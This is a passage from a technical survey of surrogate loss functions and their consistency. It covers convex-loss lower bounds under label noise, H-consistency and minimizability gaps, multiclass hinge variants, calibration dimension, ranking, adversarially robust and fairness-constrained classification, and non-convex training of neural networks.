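No fixed convex loss has a comparable guarantee. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved this for label noise whose rate varies with the input and is at most q. For every decreasing convex loss, there is a distribution with a margin of γ on which the minimiser's error rate is at least the smaller of q/(8γ) and 1/2. With q = 1%, this lower bound is 12.5% for γ = 0.01 and 50% for γ = 0.00125, although the best linear classifier has an error rate of at most 1%.

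The proof compares the slope of the loss at a margin of z with the slope at -z. For some losses, there is a z where the slope at -z is more than 2(1 - q)/q times as steep as at z, or 198 times for q = 1%. A few flipped labels on examples with large scores can then strongly influence the weights. The other losses stay fairly steep at positive margins, so examples that the classifier already gets right keep changing the weights. These losses can fail even on clean data, as the unhinged loss does. No convex loss avoids both problems, because one with a gentle slope at large negative margins must be nearly as steep at large positive margins.

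They also prove that their algorithm, which relies on a convex loss only where the scores are far from zero, can't bring the error rate below a constant fraction of q with any other convex loss.

An adversary may also choose which labels to flip, with no limit at any single input. Nothing efficient works for all input distributions in this case, so the question is what happens when the inputs are well spread. Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues (2020), in *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise*, take inputs from a normal distribution and flip the labels of some points far from the origin. This one distribution defeats every convex loss at once. Let OPT be the lowest error rate of any linear classifier. Ignoring constants, the minimiser's error rate is at least

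- OPT × √ln(1/OPT) for normally distributed inputs;
- OPT × ln(1/OPT) for some distributions with heavier, exponential tails;
- OPT^(1 - 1/s) for some distributions whose density falls off only like a power of the distance, where s > 2 measures how fast.

For OPT = 0.1%, these are about 2.6, 6.9 and, with s = 3, 10 times OPT.

Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues do better with a sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(m/σ)), and weights of length 1. The loss is almost flat for large scores, so flipped labels far from the boundary hardly matter. But the width σ can't be too small, since only the examples closest to the boundary would then count, and all of those could have wrong labels. With a suitable σ, stochastic gradient descent reaches a constant multiple of OPT for all three kinds of input. Every point where the gradient is nearly zero is good enough, so it doesn't have to find the global minimum.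 The sigmoid's failures on the four-point problem are consistent with this result, because the inputs there were not spread out like these three kinds.

For normally distributed inputs, however, the constant from their proof exceeds a million. The theorem therefore shows that the sigmoid does better as OPT tends to zero, but not which loss to prefer at an OPT of 1%, where the penalty for convexity is a factor of about 2 times an unknown constant.

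### What convex training does achieve

These lower bounds leave room for useful guarantees. Frei, Cao and Gu (2020), in *Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces with Gradient Descent via Soft Margins*, start from the best linear classifier with weights of length 1 and multiply them by V. If no input is longer than 1, the average logistic loss is then at most

(1 + V) OPT + (the share of inputs within γ of the boundary) + ln(1 + exp(-Vγ)).

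The first term covers the mistakes, the second covers the correct examples near the boundary, and the third covers all the others. Gradient descent reaches a loss close to this value or below it. Each mistake has a logistic loss of at least ln 2, so the error rate is at most the loss divided by ln 2. If no input is within 0.1 of the boundary and OPT is 0.1%, V ≈ 46 gives the lowest limit on the error rate, 8.2%. The hinge bound of Ben-David and colleagues gives 1.1% in the same case.

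Because of the second term, the argument does not need a strict margin. For many smooth distributions, including the normal distribution, at most a fraction 2γ of the inputs lie within distance γ of any given boundary through the origin. Choosing γ to balance OPT/γ against γ gives an error rate of order √OPT, up to logarithmic factors. For example, an OPT of 0.01% gives an error rate of order 1%.

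Ji, Ahn and colleagues (2022) proved in *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss* that the logistic minimiser's worst-case error rate is of order √OPT. In their data, the best boundary is vertical. The data include some mislabelled examples and two dense strips of correctly labelled examples right next to the boundary, one at the upper right and one at the lower left. The examples in the strips have small margins, so the logistic loss can be reduced by moving the boundary away from them, which tilts it by an angle of order √OPT. The resulting error rate is at least √OPT/(60π), a bound that exceeds OPT only when OPT is less than about 0.003%. If the density of the inputs changes gradually with direction, there are no such strips, and the logistic minimiser's error rate is at most a constant multiple of OPT when the inputs are bounded.

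Ji and colleagues handle the general case by adding a second convex problem. Logistic regression first finds a direction v within an angle of order √OPT of the best one. The second stage then trains on the linear hinge max(0, -m), one random example at a time, and allows only weights with w·v ≥ 1. Correctly classified examples contribute no gradient under this loss, so the strips lose their influence. The linear hinge is not calibrated, and w = 0 would minimize it if the constraint did not exclude that point.

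For bounded inputs, the second stage reaches a constant multiple of OPT. For unbounded inputs with light tails, such as normally distributed ones, a factor of ln(1/OPT) remains, so the method does not match the sigmoid's rate. The guarantee also applies only to the best of the weight vectors produced during training, and choosing that one requires more labelled examples.

Support vector machines often withstand wrong labels better than any of these worst cases suggest. Talwar (2020), in *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization*, explains this for high-dimensional inputs. He assumes that the correctly labelled data have a margin of at least a constant times (log d)/√d, where d is the number of features, and that each class is a mixture of a few evenly spread clouds. Under these assumptions, even if an adversary flips a constant fraction of the training labels, the hinge minimiser's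 error rate on clean data still shrinks like a power of 1/d.

The proof looks at the balance of pulls on the weights at the minimum instead of the value of the loss. If the classifier got a typical clean example wrong, many other clean examples would have similar margins, since the clouds are dense in every direction. Each of them would pull the weights towards the correct separator with a strength of at least the margin γ. The combined pull of the flipped examples opposing this is at most the length of the sum of their vectors yx. In d dimensions these vectors mostly point in different directions, so the sum is only about 1/√d times as long as it would be if they were all aligned. In the ten-example problem, by contrast, the one bad example contributes a pull of 20 and the nine good ones a total of only 9. If the adversary can move the inputs as well as flip the labels, it can align the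 vectors, and the hinge loss then tolerates only a fraction of corrupted examples of order γ.

### Transfer bounds for a restricted family

All of these results rely on assumptions about the data. H-consistency bounds take a different approach and put the restriction on the models into the transfer bound itself. Let H be the set of models that training can choose from. The bounds compare a model with the best one in H instead of the best classifier of any kind. They also need a correction, the minimizability gap, which *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* defines as

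For a class of models H, M is the lowest risk of any model in H minus the average over x of the lowest conditional risk that any model in H reaches at x.

The first term makes one model serve all inputs, and the second lets us pick a different model from H for each input, so M is never negative. Each loss has its own gap. An H-consistency bound has the form

(error rate of f) - (lowest error rate in H) + M₀₁ ≤ Γ((surrogate risk of f) - (lowest surrogate risk in H) + M_φ),

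where M₀₁ is the gap of the 0-1 loss, M_φ is the gap of the surrogate, and Γ is an increasing function that does not depend on the distribution.

In the ten-example problem, H contains all scores wx. Some model in H has zero hinge loss at x = 1, and another has zero hinge loss at x = 20, so the second term of the gap is zero. The gap is therefore 0.945 for the hinge loss and 0.1 for the 0-1 loss. For the hinge loss, Γ(t) = t. At w = -0.05, the left side is 0.9 - 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.9 and the right side is 0.945. The bound holds, but it guarantees only that the error rate is at most 94.5%.

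This example also shows that an H-consistency bound can be the ordinary transfer bound in another form. This happens whenever the models in H can give any score at each single input, because the excess risk within H plus the gap then equals the excess risk over all functions.

The bound changes when the scores are limited. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* considers scores w·x + b with inputs of length at most 1, a cap on the length of w and |b| ≤ B. At x = 0 the score is b, so its absolute value is at most B. Moving the score from 0 to min(B, 1) on the correct side lowers the conditional hinge risk by min(B, 1)θ. So Γ(t) = t/min(B, 1), and with B = 0.5 the bound is twice as large as the ordinary one. For networks with one hidden layer, the formula is the same except that B is multiplied by the cap on the output weights. The thesis proves that bounds of this type are tight, meaning that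 for each value of the left side, some distribution and some model come as close to equality as we like.

These bounds do not control the gap, which depends on the distribution and on H. According to the thesis, we can't hope to estimate or minimise it. Mao and colleagues note that even after perfect training, the bound allows an excess error within H of Γ(M_φ) - M₀₁, which is 0.845 in the ten-example problem. They sharpen Γ for data with little label noise, but both gaps remain. For linear models, some such term is unavoidable, because the example with a 99% error rate rules out any bound that depends only on the excess surrogate risk within H.

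The gap is zero in a few cases. For the logistic loss, it is zero when the best score ln(η/(1 - η)) is a linear function of the features, which logistic regression assumes as a statistical model. For the hinge loss, it is zero when some linear classifier in H gives every example a margin of at least 1. Outside such cases, a linear score almost never equals the best hinge score, which jumps between -1 and 1.

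To compare losses, we have to compare their gaps as well as their functions Γ. Ordinary transfer bounds have the same difficulty, since they also require comparing how well H approximates the best scores under each loss. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* argues that comparing Γ is enough, but later concludes that the gaps are the main difference between the usual smooth losses, because Γ has the same square-root form for all of them.

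Earlier studies examined only whether minimising a surrogate within H leads to the best classifier in H in the limit. According to the thesis, Long and Servedio reported in 2013 that some losses that have this property but are not consistent over all functions did much better in experiments than a loss that is. Mingyuan Zhang and Shivani Agarwal investigated this in 2020 and found that the family searched during training matters as much as the loss. They constructed a larger family of piecewise linear scores and showed that minimising a surrogate over it leads to the best linear classifier, even though minimising the same surrogate over linear scores does not.

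## More than two classes and targets other than error

The guarantees so far concern two labels and the error rate. Many problems have more labels, such as the objects a photograph might show, and many need a different measure of mistakes, as when a search engine ranks documents. Gradient methods still work when the loss is convex, but calibration is harder to get, and two of the best-known extensions of the hinge loss are not calibrated.

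### One score per class

With k classes, the model computes a score for each class, u₁ to uₖ, and predicts the class with the highest score. Let p₁ to pₖ be the probabilities of the classes at a given input. The best prediction is the class with the largest p.

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities,

qⱼ = exp(uⱼ) / (exp(u₁) + ... + exp(uₖ)),

and the cross-entropy loss for an example with label y is -ln q_y. With two classes it equals ln(1 + exp(-m)), the logistic loss, where the score f(x) is the difference u₁ - u₂.

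If the true class probabilities are p and the model predicts q, the expected cross-entropy exceeds its minimum by the relative entropy, the sum of pⱼ ln(pⱼ/qⱼ) over the classes. This is zero only when q = p, so minimising the expected cross-entropy recovers every class probability, as Tan and Zhang explain in *On Loss Functions and Regret Bounds for Multi-category Classification* (2020). If the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the best scores put class 1 ahead of each of the others by ln(4/3) ≈ 0.29.

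The transfer bound doesn't get worse with more classes. Let p be the true class probabilities and q the model's. If the model predicts class j when class i is the most likely, the excess error is pᵢ - pⱼ. Since qⱼ ≥ qᵢ, this is at most |pᵢ - qᵢ| + |pⱼ - qⱼ|. By Pinsker's inequality, the sum of |p - q| over all classes is at most √(2 × relative entropy). So the excess error is at most √(2 × excess cross-entropy risk), the same bound as for the logistic loss.

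### Three ways to extend the hinge

The hinge loss has several natural extensions. For an example with label y, they are:

- Crammer and Singer: the largest value of max(0, 1 - (u_y - uⱼ)) over the other classes j;
- Weston and Watkins: the sum of the same terms over the other classes;
- Lee, Lin and Wahba: the sum of max(0, uⱼ + 1/(k - 1)) over the other classes, with all k scores adding up to zero.

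With two classes, all three reduce to the ordinary hinge loss. With three, they come apart.

Take an input whose classes have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If the scores are equal, the Crammer-Singer loss is 1 for every label. With scores (1, 0, 0) it is 0 when the label is class 1 and 2 otherwise, so the expected loss is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Equal scores are better, and nothing beats them. Suppose the top class has probability p and leads the next one by g. The loss is at least 1 - g if the label is the top class and at least 1 + g if it isn't, so the expected loss is at least

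1 + (1 - 2p)g.

When p, the probability of the most likely class, is below 1/2, scoring any class above the others raises the expected loss. The minimiser is therefore a tie, which doesn't show which class is most likely. It would be the same tie if class 2 were the one with probability 0.4. With probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the scores (1, 0, 0) have an expected loss of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, compared with 1 for a tie, and the minimiser correctly gives class 1 the highest score.

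The Weston-Watkins loss gives the right answer for the first input, since the scores (1, 0, 0) have an expected loss of 1.8 and equal scores have 2. It fails when the class probabilities are 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. The scores (1, 0, 0) still have an expected loss of 1.8, but (1, 1, 0) has 1.75, so the best scores tie the two most probable classes.

Adding 1/(k - 1) to every score shows why the Lee-Lin-Wahba loss works. The shifted scores add up to k/(k - 1), and each unit of shifted score on class j adds 1 - pⱼ to the expected loss. The expected loss is therefore smallest when the whole total is on the class with the largest p.

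| Class probabilities | Cross-entropy | Crammer-Singer | Weston-Watkins | Lee-Lin-Wahba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | class 1 | class 1 | class 1 | class 1 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | class 1 | three-way tie | class 1 | class 1 |
| 0.4, 0.35, 0.25 | class 1 | three-way tie | classes 1 and 2 tie | class 1 |

The Lee-Lin-Wahba loss also has a linear transfer bound. The predicted class has the largest shifted score, which is at least 1/(k - 1). If its probability is δ below that of the most likely class, the expected loss is at least δ/(k - 1) above its minimum. The excess error is therefore at most k - 1 times the excess surrogate risk. With two classes this is the ordinary hinge bound. With a thousand classes, an excess surrogate risk of 0.01 gives a bound above 1, which doesn't limit the error at all. The same excess risk under cross-entropy limits the excess error to 0.14.

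### A criterion for any number of classes

Zhang, in a second 2004 paper, and Ambuj Tewari and Peter Bartlett, in 2007, extended calibration to more than two classes. *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices* (Ramaswamy and Agarwal, 2014) extended it to any target with finitely many labels and predictions. A surrogate is calibrated for a target if, for every distribution p over the labels, the scores that lead to a suboptimal prediction have an expected surrogate loss bounded away from the minimum. As with two classes, calibration is equivalent to consistency.

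The criterion is easiest to picture with three classes, where the possible values of p fill a triangle. The target divides the triangle into regions according to which prediction is best. Each score vector also has a region, the set of p for which it minimises the expected surrogate loss. If the surrogate is calibrated, each score vector's region must fit inside a single region of the target. Under the Crammer-Singer loss, the region of equal scores contains every p with no entry above 1/2. It overlaps the regions of all three classes, so no rule for turning equal scores into a prediction can be right for every p in it. With two classes, a surrogate with a kink at zero fails in the same way.

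Ramaswamy and Agarwal also prove a converse that makes calibration easy to check for polyhedral losses. The loss is calibrated if the regions of finitely many score vectors together cover all p and each of these regions lies inside one region of the target.

With two classes, a formula gives ψ in the transfer bound for any margin loss, but for several classes researchers had to derive each bound separately. *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions* (Ávila Pires and Szepesvári, 2016) reduced the problem to a two-class calculation for the cross-entropy loss, the Lee-Lin-Wahba loss and the one-versus-all loss, which trains one two-class classifier per class. The method does not cover the Weston-Watkins loss.

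### What an inconsistent hinge is good for

A tie in the scores is useful if the classifier may decline to answer. Ramaswamy and Agarwal give the example of medical diagnosis, where asking a person can be better than risking a misdiagnosis. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one and 1/2 for abstaining. Abstaining is then the best choice exactly when no class has a probability above 1/2, which is also when the Crammer-Singer minimiser is a tie. The Crammer-Singer loss is therefore consistent for classification with an option to abstain.

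In practice the trained scores are never exactly equal, so the classifier needs a threshold. It can predict the top class if that class leads the next by more than 1/2 and abstain otherwise. On the input with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, predicting class 1 has an expected cost of 0.6, which is 0.1 more than abstaining. If class 1 leads by more than 1/2, the expected Crammer-Singer loss is more than 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.1, which exceeds its minimum of 1 by more than 0.1. Checking the other cases in the same way shows that the excess cost is never more than the excess surrogate risk.

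Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner proved in *An Embedding Framework for the Design and Analysis of Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates* (2022) that every polyhedral loss is consistent for some target with finitely many predictions. A polyhedral loss has a finite set of score vectors, usually its corners, such that for any label probabilities p at least one of them minimises the expected loss. The target is the table of the loss's values on this set, with one row per score vector and one column per label. For the two-class hinge, the set is {-1, 1} and the values are 0 and 2, which is twice the 0-1 loss. For the Crammer-Singer loss with three classes, the set is (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0). The values are 0 for a right answer, 2 for a wrong one and 1 for the tie, which is twice the loss for classification with abstention when abstaining has a penalty of 1/2.

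The 2019 paper *An Embedding Framework for Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates* gives a shorter test. A surrogate embeds a target in this way exactly when the two have the same lowest expected loss for every p.

The rule that turns scores into predictions also matters. If we trained with the ordinary hinge loss but predicted +1 only for scores of at least 1, the best scores, -1 and 1, would still give the right labels. But when η is above 1/2, a score just below 1 would give the wrong label, however close it was to 1. Finocchiaro and colleagues prove that a polyhedral loss with a given prediction rule is calibrated exactly when every score that leads to a suboptimal prediction is at least some fixed distance from the best scores, and they give a procedure for constructing such a rule. The linear transfer bound of Frongillo and Waggoner then applies, but only to the target that the loss embeds.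 Many commonly used polyhedral losses are inconsistent for the target their designers intended.

The framework has identified the actual targets of several such losses.

- The Weston-Watkins loss is consistent for sorting the classes into ordered groups. Its minimiser at 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 puts classes 1 and 2 in the first group and class 3 in the second.
- The Lovász hinge is for problems where a model makes several yes-or-no predictions at once and the cost depends on which of them are wrong. It is inconsistent for such costs unless they simply add up over the predictions. What it does solve is a version in which the model may abstain on some of them.
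- In top-5 classification, a model names five classes and is right if the label is among them. One earlier loss for this task instead embeds a target where the model may name fewer classes, and a miss costs 6 if it names five but only 1.2 if it names one.

The reverse also holds: every target with finitely many labels and predictions has a consistent polyhedral loss. The construction starts from the target's lowest expected cost and takes its conjugate, as Cao and colleagues do after adding the entropy. For the error rate, it gives

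L(u, y) = max over m from 1 to k of (1 - 1/m + the average of the m highest scores) - u_y.

When the class probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, this loss averages 0.6 for the scores (1, 0, 0) and 0.67 for equal scores, so it avoids the Crammer-Singer failure. Researchers had shown that several earlier polyhedral (convex and piecewise linear) losses for top-5 classification were inconsistent, and had suggested that no polyhedral loss could be consistent for that task. The same construction gives a consistent one.

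### How many scores a target needs

The construction uses one score per label, which is impractical when the labels are whole sequences or rankings. Ramaswamy and Agarwal therefore defined the convex calibration dimension, the smallest number of scores with which a convex loss can be calibrated for a given target.

For the error rate with k classes, a convex surrogate needs at least k - 1 scores. That many is enough for any target, because k - 1 scores can represent all the class probabilities, and a squared loss will estimate them. To see why fewer can't work, suppose all classes are equally likely and some score vector minimises the expected loss. Then the subgradients for the k labels, weighted by the class probabilities p, can be chosen to add up to zero. With d scores this gives d equations, and if d is less than k - 1, we can move p along a line through the equal probabilities while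 still satisfying them all. The same score vector remains a minimiser, but the most likely class is different on the two sides of the equal probabilities, so the scores can't determine which class to predict.

Other targets need far fewer scores.

| Target | Scores needed |
|---|---|
| Error rate, k classes | k - 1 |
| Error rate with an option to abstain at cost 1/2 | at most log₂ k, rounded up |
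| Distance between ordered labels, such as star ratings | 1 |
| Number of wrong tags out of r | at most r |

For star ratings, a single score a with the loss |a - y| is enough, because the minimiser is the median rating, which is also the best prediction. When the model is allowed to abstain, each class gets a code of +1s and -1s, and the loss is the largest of the ordinary hinge losses on the digits of the code. A thousand classes need 10 scores, compared with 999 when the target is the error rate. Finocchiaro and colleagues show how to turn the scores into a prediction. The model abstains if any score is between -1/2 and 1/2, and otherwise predicts the class whose code matches the signs. Fewer scores are needed because the model doesn't have to find the most likely class when none has a probability above 1/2.

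### Rankings

A search engine usually gives each document one score and sorts the documents by score. Whether a convex loss can train these scores consistently depends on how we measure ranking quality.

For NDCG, a common measure that gives credit for relevant documents and more credit near the top, r scores are enough. Pairwise disagreement counts the user preferences ("this document before that one") that the ranking reverses. In 2010 John Duchi and colleagues showed that several popular convex losses are inconsistent for this measure, and conjectured that no convex loss is consistent for it when each document gets one score and the documents are sorted by score. Clément Calauzènes and colleagues proved the conjecture in 2012, along with the same result for mean average precision, a measure based on the share of relevant documents above each point in the list.

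Ramaswamy and Agarwal proved the stronger result that a convex calibrated loss for pairwise disagreement needs at least r(r - 1)/2 - 2 scores, however we turn them into a ranking. For mean average precision, it needs at least r(r - 1)/2 - 4. With 10 documents, these lower bounds are 43 and 41. Convex consistent losses for these measures exist, but not with r scores. For pairwise disagreement, r(r - 1)/2 scores are enough, one for each pair of documents, and a squared loss can fit each score to the net preference between the two.

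That moves the difficulty from training to prediction, which now requires finding the ranking that minimizes the total weight of the pairwise preferences it reverses. This is the minimum feedback arc set problem, which is NP-hard when the preferences can form cycles. Sorting the items instead is fast, but the method is then no longer consistent.

### Errors under adversarial perturbation

If an attacker can move each input by up to a distance R before the classifier sees it, a prediction counts as wrong when any allowed move makes it wrong. The natural surrogate is the highest value of φ(m) that the attacker can cause. For a linear score with weights w, that value is φ(m - R|w|), where m is the margin before the attack. This is convex in w, so training is no harder in principle. But no convex loss is consistent for this target, even with two classes.

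Suppose half of the data is at x = 0.5 with the label +1, half is at x = -0.5 with the label -1, and the attacker can move each input by a distance of up to R = 1. The attacker can move every input to x = 0, where the classifier can give only one label, so the error rate under attack is at least 50%. A classifier that always predicts +1 has an error rate of exactly 50%. The score f(x) = 0.01x classifies every unperturbed input correctly, but the attacker can flip every prediction, so its error rate under attack is 100%.

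The convex surrogate gives this score almost the same risk as the best one. An attacker can move every point to x = 0, so the surrogate risk under attack is at least the average of φ(f(0)) and φ(-f(0)), which is at least φ(0) because φ is convex. A score of zero everywhere reaches this minimum. For the hinge loss the minimum is 1, and f(x) = 0.01x has a risk of 1.005. Shrinking 0.01 toward zero brings the risk as close to the minimum as we like, while the error rate under attack stays at 100%.

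The proposed replacements are non-convex, so training is no longer guaranteed to find the minimum. One is the ramp loss, which caps the hinge loss at 1. Its average is 1/2 for the constant score 1 and 1 for f(x) = 0.01x, so it distinguishes the two. Natalie Frank and Jonathan Niles-Weed proved in 2023 that a surrogate of this kind is consistent exactly when its lowest conditional risk at η = 1/2 is below φ(0). The ramp loss meets this condition, but the sigmoid and all convex losses fail it. The counterexample requires an attacker strong enough to make the two classes overlap. If they stay separate under every allowed attack, a score with a large margin everywhere makes the hinge surrogate zero, and the problem does not arise.

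### Fairness-constrained error

Lenders and employers may want a classifier that is accurate and also treats two groups alike, for example by approving the same share of each. A common approach adds a penalty to the error rate, proportional to the gap between the two groups' approval rates. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, from November 2026, shows when a convex surrogate is consistent for such a target.

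Let h(x) be the probability that an applicant with features x belongs to group 1, π the overall share of group 1, and λ the weight of the penalty. The best rule approves an applicant when

S(x) = η(x) - λ(h(x) - π)

is above 1/2. So the penalty lowers the score of applicants who look typical of group 1. An existing method uses the logistic loss and adds λ(c - π)f(x), where c is 1 for members of group 1 and 0 for the others. At a score of a, the expected loss is ln(1 + exp(a)) - S(x)a. Its minimiser satisfies 1/(1 + exp(-a)) = S(x), so the sign is right. The additional term is linear in the score, which keeps the objective convex, and the transfer bound is the same square root as for the logistic loss alone.

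*Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* describes two problems, one of which is that the classification loss and the loss in the fairness term can be mismatched even if each is suitable by itself. At a score of zero, the hinge loss has slopes of -1 and +1 for the two labels, twice those of the logistic loss. If we combine the hinge loss with a fairness term that matches the logistic loss, the best score changes sign where η(x) - 1/2 = (λ/2)(h(x) - π), so only half of the intended penalty takes effect. Doubling the fairness term fixes this. In general, the difference between the two labels' slopes at zero has to match the corresponding difference for the two groups.

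The second problem is that too large a λ makes S(x) negative for some applicants. The expected loss then has no minimum, because it falls without limit as their scores go to minus infinity. With π = 0.5, this happens for an applicant with η = 0.1 and h = 0.9 when λ is above 0.25. The highest usable λ therefore depends on the data. In a simulation with 20,000 examples, the limit was 1.18, and the excess risk stayed small below it and rose steeply above it.

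The paper also tests a version of the method on 150,000 credit records, where the fairness goal is instead to detect the same share of future defaulters among borrowers under 25 as among older ones. Only 6.7% of the borrowers defaulted, and a standard support vector machine missed all of them. Giving a missed default four times the weight of a false alarm reduced the share missed to 64%, with a gap of 12.7 percentage points between the age groups. As λ increased, the gap first shrank and then grew again, probably because the penalty depends on the signed difference between the groups, so a large λ pushes the difference past zero.

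## Neural networks, where the loss is convex only in the scores

The training guarantees so far assume that the scores are linear in the weights. In a neural network, each layer multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its own weights, so the scores depend on products of weights from different layers. Cross-entropy is still convex in the network's scores, but it is not convex in the weights, which are what training adjusts.

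### Saddles and dead units

The smallest such network has two weights, a and b, and the score f(x) = abx. On one example, x = 1 with the label +1, the logistic loss is ln(1 + exp(-ab)). The weights (2, 2) and (-2, -2) both give a score of 4 and a loss of 0.02. Halfway between them, at (0, 0), the loss is 0.69, so the loss is not convex in the weights. Larger networks have the same problem. Swapping two hidden units together with their weights leaves every score unchanged, but averaging the original and swapped weights makes the two units identical, which usually raises the loss.

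The gradient at (0, 0) is zero, although the point is not a minimum. If a = -b at the start, gradient descent with small steps converges to (0, 0). From any other start, the absolute value of a + b grows at every step and the weights eventually move away, so gradient descent from random starting weights is almost certain not to get stuck there.

At other bad points, no small change in the weights lowers the loss. Most networks apply a non-linear function between layers, often the ReLU, max(0, z). With f(x) = b max(0, ax), a = -1 and b = 1, the hidden unit outputs zero for every positive x. The loss on the example is 0.69 and stays there under any small change in the weights, although a = 1 would give 0.31. The loss is flat here, as the 0-1 loss is, but the flatness comes from the ReLU inside the network, so using a loss that is convex in the scores doesn't remove it.

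Auer, Herbster and Warmuth show in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons* that the number of local minima can grow exponentially with the number of inputs even for a single neuron, if it applies the logistic function to a linear score and we train it on the square loss. Training the same neuron on the logistic loss is ordinary logistic regression, which is convex.

### Convergence to stationary points

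The steady-descent argument for the logistic loss uses convexity only in its last step, so the rest of it still applies to neural networks. If the loss is β-smooth, a step of size 1/β lowers it by at least |g|²/(2β), where g is the gradient. The loss can't fall below zero, so after T steps at least one gradient had a squared length of at most 2β/T times the starting loss. A ten-class network that starts with equal scores has a loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.3. With β = 10, at least one gradient in the first 10,000 steps has a length of at most 0.07.

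For a convex function, a small gradient also means a loss close to its minimum, because the loss exceeds the minimum by at most |g| times the distance to the best weights. Without convexity, a small gradient means only that the weights are near a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, as in the example of the dead unit. The constant β is also less reliable in a network, since the curvature can grow with the weights.

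ReLU networks also have kinks, and the earlier definition of a subgradient fails for non-convex functions such as -|w|, because no line touches its graph at zero and stays below it. Frank Clarke's definition from the 1970s takes the limits of the slopes at differentiable points approaching the kink, and includes all weighted averages of those limits. At zero, this gives every slope from -1 to 1 for |w|, as before, and the same set for -|w|. Zero therefore counts as a stationary point of both functions, although it is the maximum of -|w|.

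In 2018 Damek Davis, Dmitriy Drusvyatskiy and colleagues proved that the stochastic subgradient method, with suitably shrinking steps and weights that stay bounded, can converge only to points that are stationary in Clarke's sense. Their theorem covers networks built from ReLUs, maxima, exponentials and logarithms, which includes nearly all networks in use. It does not bound the number of steps or the final loss.

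### Very wide networks

A guarantee for the global minimum returns when the network has an enormous number of hidden units. Suppose the score is

f(x) = (a₁b₁ + ... + a_M b_M) x / √M,

and each weight starts at +1 or -1 at random. To raise the score at x = 1 by 1, gradient descent moves each weight by only about 1/(2√M), or 0.005 when M = 10,000, because all 2M weights contribute. Weights that move so little hardly change the slopes of the score, so the score is nearly linear in them and a convex loss is nearly convex in them.

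Arthur Jacot and colleagues developed this idea in 2018, and Simon Du and colleagues used it to prove that gradient descent on the square loss can fit the training data exactly in a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs. Their theorem needs the number of hidden units to grow like n⁶ for n training examples, and n⁶ is 10¹⁸ when n is a thousand. Later proofs need far fewer units. A larger limitation is that the weights of the hidden units in such a network barely change from their random starting values, whereas useful networks learn their own features.

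### What the loss still controls

The gradient with respect to the weights is the product of the slopes of the loss with respect to the scores and the slopes of the scores with respect to the weights. The loss function determines only the first factor, but that factor matters a great deal.

Let p be the probability that the model gives to the true class. Training on cross-entropy, -ln p, pushes the true class's score up with a gradient of size 1 - p. We could instead maximise p, which is the expected accuracy when we draw the prediction at random from the model's probabilities. The gradient then has size p(1 - p). For p = 0.001, the two sizes are 0.999 and about 0.001. With two classes, 1 - p is the sigmoid loss, so the small gradient again comes from the flat part of the sigmoid.

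Suppose a model gives the correct class of a two-class example probability p = 0.001, and we take gradient steps directly on the margin with a step size of 1. Training on cross-entropy raises p above 1/2 in 8 steps, while training on expected accuracy takes about 1,000. Starting from p = 0.000001, cross-entropy takes about 15 steps and expected accuracy about a million.

### Training directly on expected accuracy

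Chen, Gummadi and colleagues (2019) study the general version of this objective in *Surrogate Objectives for Batch Policy Optimization in One-step Decision Making*. A model chooses among K actions with softmax probabilities, each action has a reward, and training maximises the expected reward. Classification is the special case where the true class has reward 1 and the others 0. They prove that, even for a single input and a linear model, the number of local maxima of the expected reward can grow exponentially with the number of actions and features. They note in their poster that expected accuracy is differentiable, so the jumps in the 0-1 loss do not cause these local maxima.

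They also trained a ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 for 250 epochs. Training on expected accuracy gave a test error of 19.9%, against 10.4% for cross-entropy. It also gave the highest training error of all the objectives, so the problem was optimisation, not overfitting. In a much longer run, every method except the squared loss reached about 6.5%, so training directly on expected accuracy was slow but still worked on ten classes.

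Chen and colleagues propose a convex surrogate as a remedy. They first add τ times the entropy of the model's probabilities to the expected reward. The best probabilities are then the softmax of the rewards divided by τ. With K classes, their expected reward is at most τ ln K below the highest possible, a bound of 0.12 for ten classes and τ = 0.05. Maximising this smoothed objective is equivalent to minimising the relative entropy of the model's probabilities with respect to those targets, which is not convex in the scores. Swapping the two distributions gives ordinary cross-entropy with softened labels, which is convex. Chen and colleagues add a quadratic term that makes the swapped version an upper bound on the original one, so a small surrogate loss ensures a nearly optimal smoothed reward. Training on the softened cross-entropy alone gave a test error of 10.7% on CIFAR-10.

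Mei, Xiao and colleagues, in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, examine how long the flat stretches last. Gradient ascent on expected reward pushes the score of each action by

(its probability) × (its reward - the average reward).

Mei and colleagues give an example with three actions whose rewards are 0.2, 0.9 and 1. If the probabilities are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the average reward is 0.77 and the gradients with respect to the scores are -0.11, 0.09 and 0.02. The second-best action's score rises four times as fast as the best action's, so the best action's probability falls at first. They prove that for every schedule of step sizes up to 1, there are starting points from which the time to escape such a corner is at least a constant divided by the product of the reward gap and the best action's starting probability. Making that probability ten times smaller makes this lower bound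 ten times larger.

In simulations with six actions, some of the 20 random starts led to the best action quickly, while others took orders of magnitude longer. The gradients were exact, so sampling noise can't explain the difference.

The same problem occurs in systems that learn from logs of past decisions, such as recommenders. *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (2025) and *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) both prove that the standard reward estimates also have plateaus and exponentially many local maxima.

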